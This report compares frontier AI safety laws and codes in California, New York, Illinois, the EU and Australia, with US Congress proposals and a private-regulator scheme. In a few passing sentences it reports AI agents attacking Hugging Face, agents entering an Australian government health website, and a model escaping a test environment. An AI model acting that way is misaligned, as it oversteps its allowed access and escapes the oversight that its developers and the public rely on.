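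California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut them down promptly, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes the passage.

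Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that other states also moved towards transparency and away from liability after the veto.

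Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its central clause requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The words "comply with" are the main change from voluntary practice. A company that ignored its own framework used to risk mostly criticism, but California's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models. It does not set the thresholds. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

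California legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential, according to a legislative analysis of the changes. In July 2025 they added a duty to hire outside auditors, which they later removed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the attorney general lost the power to update the law's definitions. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

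Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

New York and Illinois have each filled part of that gap. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach. But a new state office will oversee the developers, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to "create, implement, publish, and annually update" a framework, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page. They must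 also pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors will examine the company's internal controls as well as its compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They can also see material the company has removed from its public documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
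| Status | Vetoed, September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027 |
| Main coverage | Models above 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | As in SB 53 | Large frontier developers, on the Californian pattern |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
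| Outside audit | Every year | None, but developers disclose any use of outside evaluators | As in SB 53 | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The deadline for Illinois comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, written after the governor signed the bill in July 2026. CSIS gives a deadline of 15 days, but its analysis only runs to June, before the signing.

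Which companies these laws cover is less clear than the table suggests. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Yet The Paypers lists Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York. Developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so outsiders cannot check which models pass the threshold.

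### Do only modest bills pass?

CSIS compared six state bills, the European code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. It concluded that the most demanding bills had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

Whole bills provide little evidence of how legislators treat a practice. Three of the four bills compared became law, and the fourth, SB 1047, passed both houses before the governor vetoed it. Individual clauses are better evidence. No later bill in the comparison repeats SB 1047's shutdown requirement. An early version of the RAISE Act would have stopped developers from releasing high-risk models, but New York's legislators removed that clause, along with a duty to use outside evaluators. California also removed its audit clause.

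Illinois is the exception, because few developers, if any, were paying for a yearly audit of their whole safety programme when its legislature finished work on SB 315 in late May 2026. Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The agents' attack on Hugging Face came in July, too late to explain the vote. Anthropic's decision in April to restrict its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws, may have helped the bill pass. A simpler explanation is that Illinois could start from a text that had already passed elsewhere and add one demanding requirement, the audit.

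California has since moved in the same direction. By mid-September Newsom had signed new bills on independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Moses reports that on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on compulsory verification, embedded auditors and kill switches. Two months later the state published proposals for safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, which *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) summarises. Newsom was therefore reconsidering two of SB 1047's main ideas within two years of vetoing it. CSIS's finding fits the period it studied, but it looks less like a lasting rule.

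### Did practice lead the law, or did companies shape it?

A statute may resemble company practice because legislators copied something that worked, or because companies blocked everything else. CSIS offers a third explanation, "coevolution", in which the same people and companies took part in several processes at once. Yoshua Bengio had supported SB 1047 before he worked on the European code. Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped lead another of the code's groups and co-wrote California's expert report. People also move between advising governments and working in industry. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, lists Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar among its writers. He helped lead the California report and, according to the guide, now works at Anthropic.

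Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before SB 1047 reached Newsom's desk, but companies were not the only influence on the law. Three advocacy groups officially sponsored SB 53, according to another California Legislature analysis. The figure of 10²⁶ operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order. All the state bills require developers to secure their models, although the proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators in 2025 left security out.

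The California and New York laws do not require outside evaluation or prohibit developers from deploying models whose risks they cannot control. Legislators removed those clauses even though some developers already admitted outside evaluators and every company that signed the Seoul commitments had promised not to deploy such models. The laws drew on existing practice, but industry opposition helped decide how much of it became compulsory.

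The compromise in SB 53 then spread to other states. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which the RAISE Act and a bill in Massachusetts moved quickly towards SB 53's final wording. Companies had copied one another's frameworks in the same way before legislators wrote versions of them into bills.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union put the same material into a code of practice, a form between a pledge and a statute. The EU's AI Act places four extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk": evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. The Act describes these duties only in broad terms, and the code, published in July 2025, supplies the detail.

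Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a company that complies with the code is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

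More than two dozen companies signed the code in the first weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright provisions. Both companies still have to meet the Act's requirements, but they lose a convenient way of proving compliance for the parts they refused, which is much more than a company gives up by declining the Paris Call.

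The code is stricter than the American statutes in several respects. If a signatory finds a model's risks unacceptable, it must restrict the model or refrain from deploying it. It must use independent evaluators unless it cannot find qualified people or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is weaker on publication, because signatories give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office but have to publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

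Clauses that American legislators dropped survived in Europe in a voluntary code. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, which makes the duty to hold back a model easier to accept. Companies still complained that outside evaluation went beyond the EU AI Act, while Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework".

### Other ways to use a voluntary standard

Legislators can also refer to existing standards, such as the NIST guide to managing AI risks. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* compares how American states have done this.

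Colorado's original AI Act required companies that use automated decision systems in areas such as employment and lending to follow the NIST guide or an equivalent. A state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards. Texas does not require companies to follow a standard, but gives those that do an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true. California and New York ask frontier developers to disclose how they use outside standards.

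A mandate applies to every company, but if the required guide has no passing score, a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. A legal defence for following a practice attracts only companies that expect claims against them. A disclosure requirement works even when standards are immature, though a developer can comply by saying that it follows very little.

#### Licensed private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a bigger reward for developers who volunteer. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. Developers could choose a body to certify them and audit them every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm a user caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

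Ball compares frontier AI with the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks a developer should not be liable for everything people do with a general-purpose technology. He also worries that judges and juries without expertise would otherwise set the first AI safety standards through individual lawsuits.

Developers could respond by choosing the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer certified by that regulator would then lose its protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a regulator known to be lax. He admits that this penalty is blunt. If one regulator had certified most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to punish so many companies for one company's failure.

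The proposal would also leave some victims without a remedy. For example, a patient harmed when a criminal used an untested model against a hospital could not sue a certified developer for ordinary carelessness. But the immunity would not have covered the accidents of summer 2026, because Ball excludes harm from a company's own use of its models, such as when a model escapes a test environment.

California adopted the private bodies in 2026 but did not grant immunity. Under SB 813, the state will approve "independent verification organizations", and developers may choose whether to hire them. If someone sues, an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, according to Moses. Victims therefore keep their claims, but developers have less reason to volunteer than they would with immunity. The state must set the approval criteria by 1 May 2027. A second law, AB 1405, will require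 AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029. Virginia and Connecticut have also enacted versions of the model.

### Australia and the US Congress

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI companies operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties: maintaining security controls, managing serious risks, giving independent evaluators access, reporting incidents rapidly, publishing safety frameworks and adapting to new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". On the same day the government released a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website.

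Australia's list supports the claim that laws take their content from company practice, since leading developers already do most of what is on it to some degree. A law requiring evaluation would be evidence against the claim that only modest rules pass. But the government has not yet published a bill or defined a frontier company, a reportable incident or the size of the penalties, and California and New York both dropped similar requirements while negotiating the final text.

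The United States has no federal equivalent. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which adopts the main elements of the state laws. It would require independent third-party assessment, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, and would block state laws on AI development for three years. In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal standards, incident reporting and independent audits before release, MeriTalk reported.

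Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks. Democrats won both houses in November, but President Trump can veto their bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) says the new majority's plans are unclear and states may move faster. Congress may matter less if the GW centre is right that developers will probably apply the strictest common standard everywhere.

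Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute since six companies signed the White House Accord, which leaves legislation for later. This is consistent with the fear that pledges replace laws, but Congress had not passed such a statute before the accord either, so the accord cannot be the main reason.

### What a statute can lose

Statutes are slow to amend, so legislators who write technical details into them risk regulating outdated methods. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, an early version of New York's RAISE Act included a special category for models made by distillation. CSIS points out that a developer could make a small, dangerous model in other ways and escape the rule. Legislators removed the category. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because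 the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

Transparency laws stay flexible by letting companies decide what their safety frameworks say, which can discourage strict promises. Suppose one developer's framework says it will halt work at a certain threshold and another's says only that it will assess the risks. Both cross the threshold, assess the risks and carry on. Under California's SB 53, the first could owe $1 million and the second nothing. The first can avoid a fine next time by deleting its promise. SB 53 allowed Anthropic to replace its pause commitment in February 2026 because the company published the new version with its reasons. The fine was probably not a big factor in that change, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue.

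A legal minimum can also lead companies to do no more than it requires. California requires only confidential summaries for models in internal use, which is less than Anthropic's Risk Reports provide. No law required Anthropic to withhold Mythos from the public, and CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled it to. A rival could release a similar model and truthfully say that it had complied with every statute.

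Compulsory reporting may make companies less open about accidents that fall outside the rules. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended limits on how information that a company volunteers about an incident can be used in later enforcement against it. The government's announcement did not mention these limits, although the government has agreed to explore similar protections. Illinois's audit rules allow penalties for auditors as well as developers, and CSIS fears that such rules will deter the small independent groups that do much of the testing.

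A statute can also stop other governments from experimenting. SB 53 prevents California cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so none of them could pass an ordinance like the one Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted for recombinant DNA research in 1977. In 2025 Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would probably have prevented Illinois from adding audits to the framework California had already enacted.
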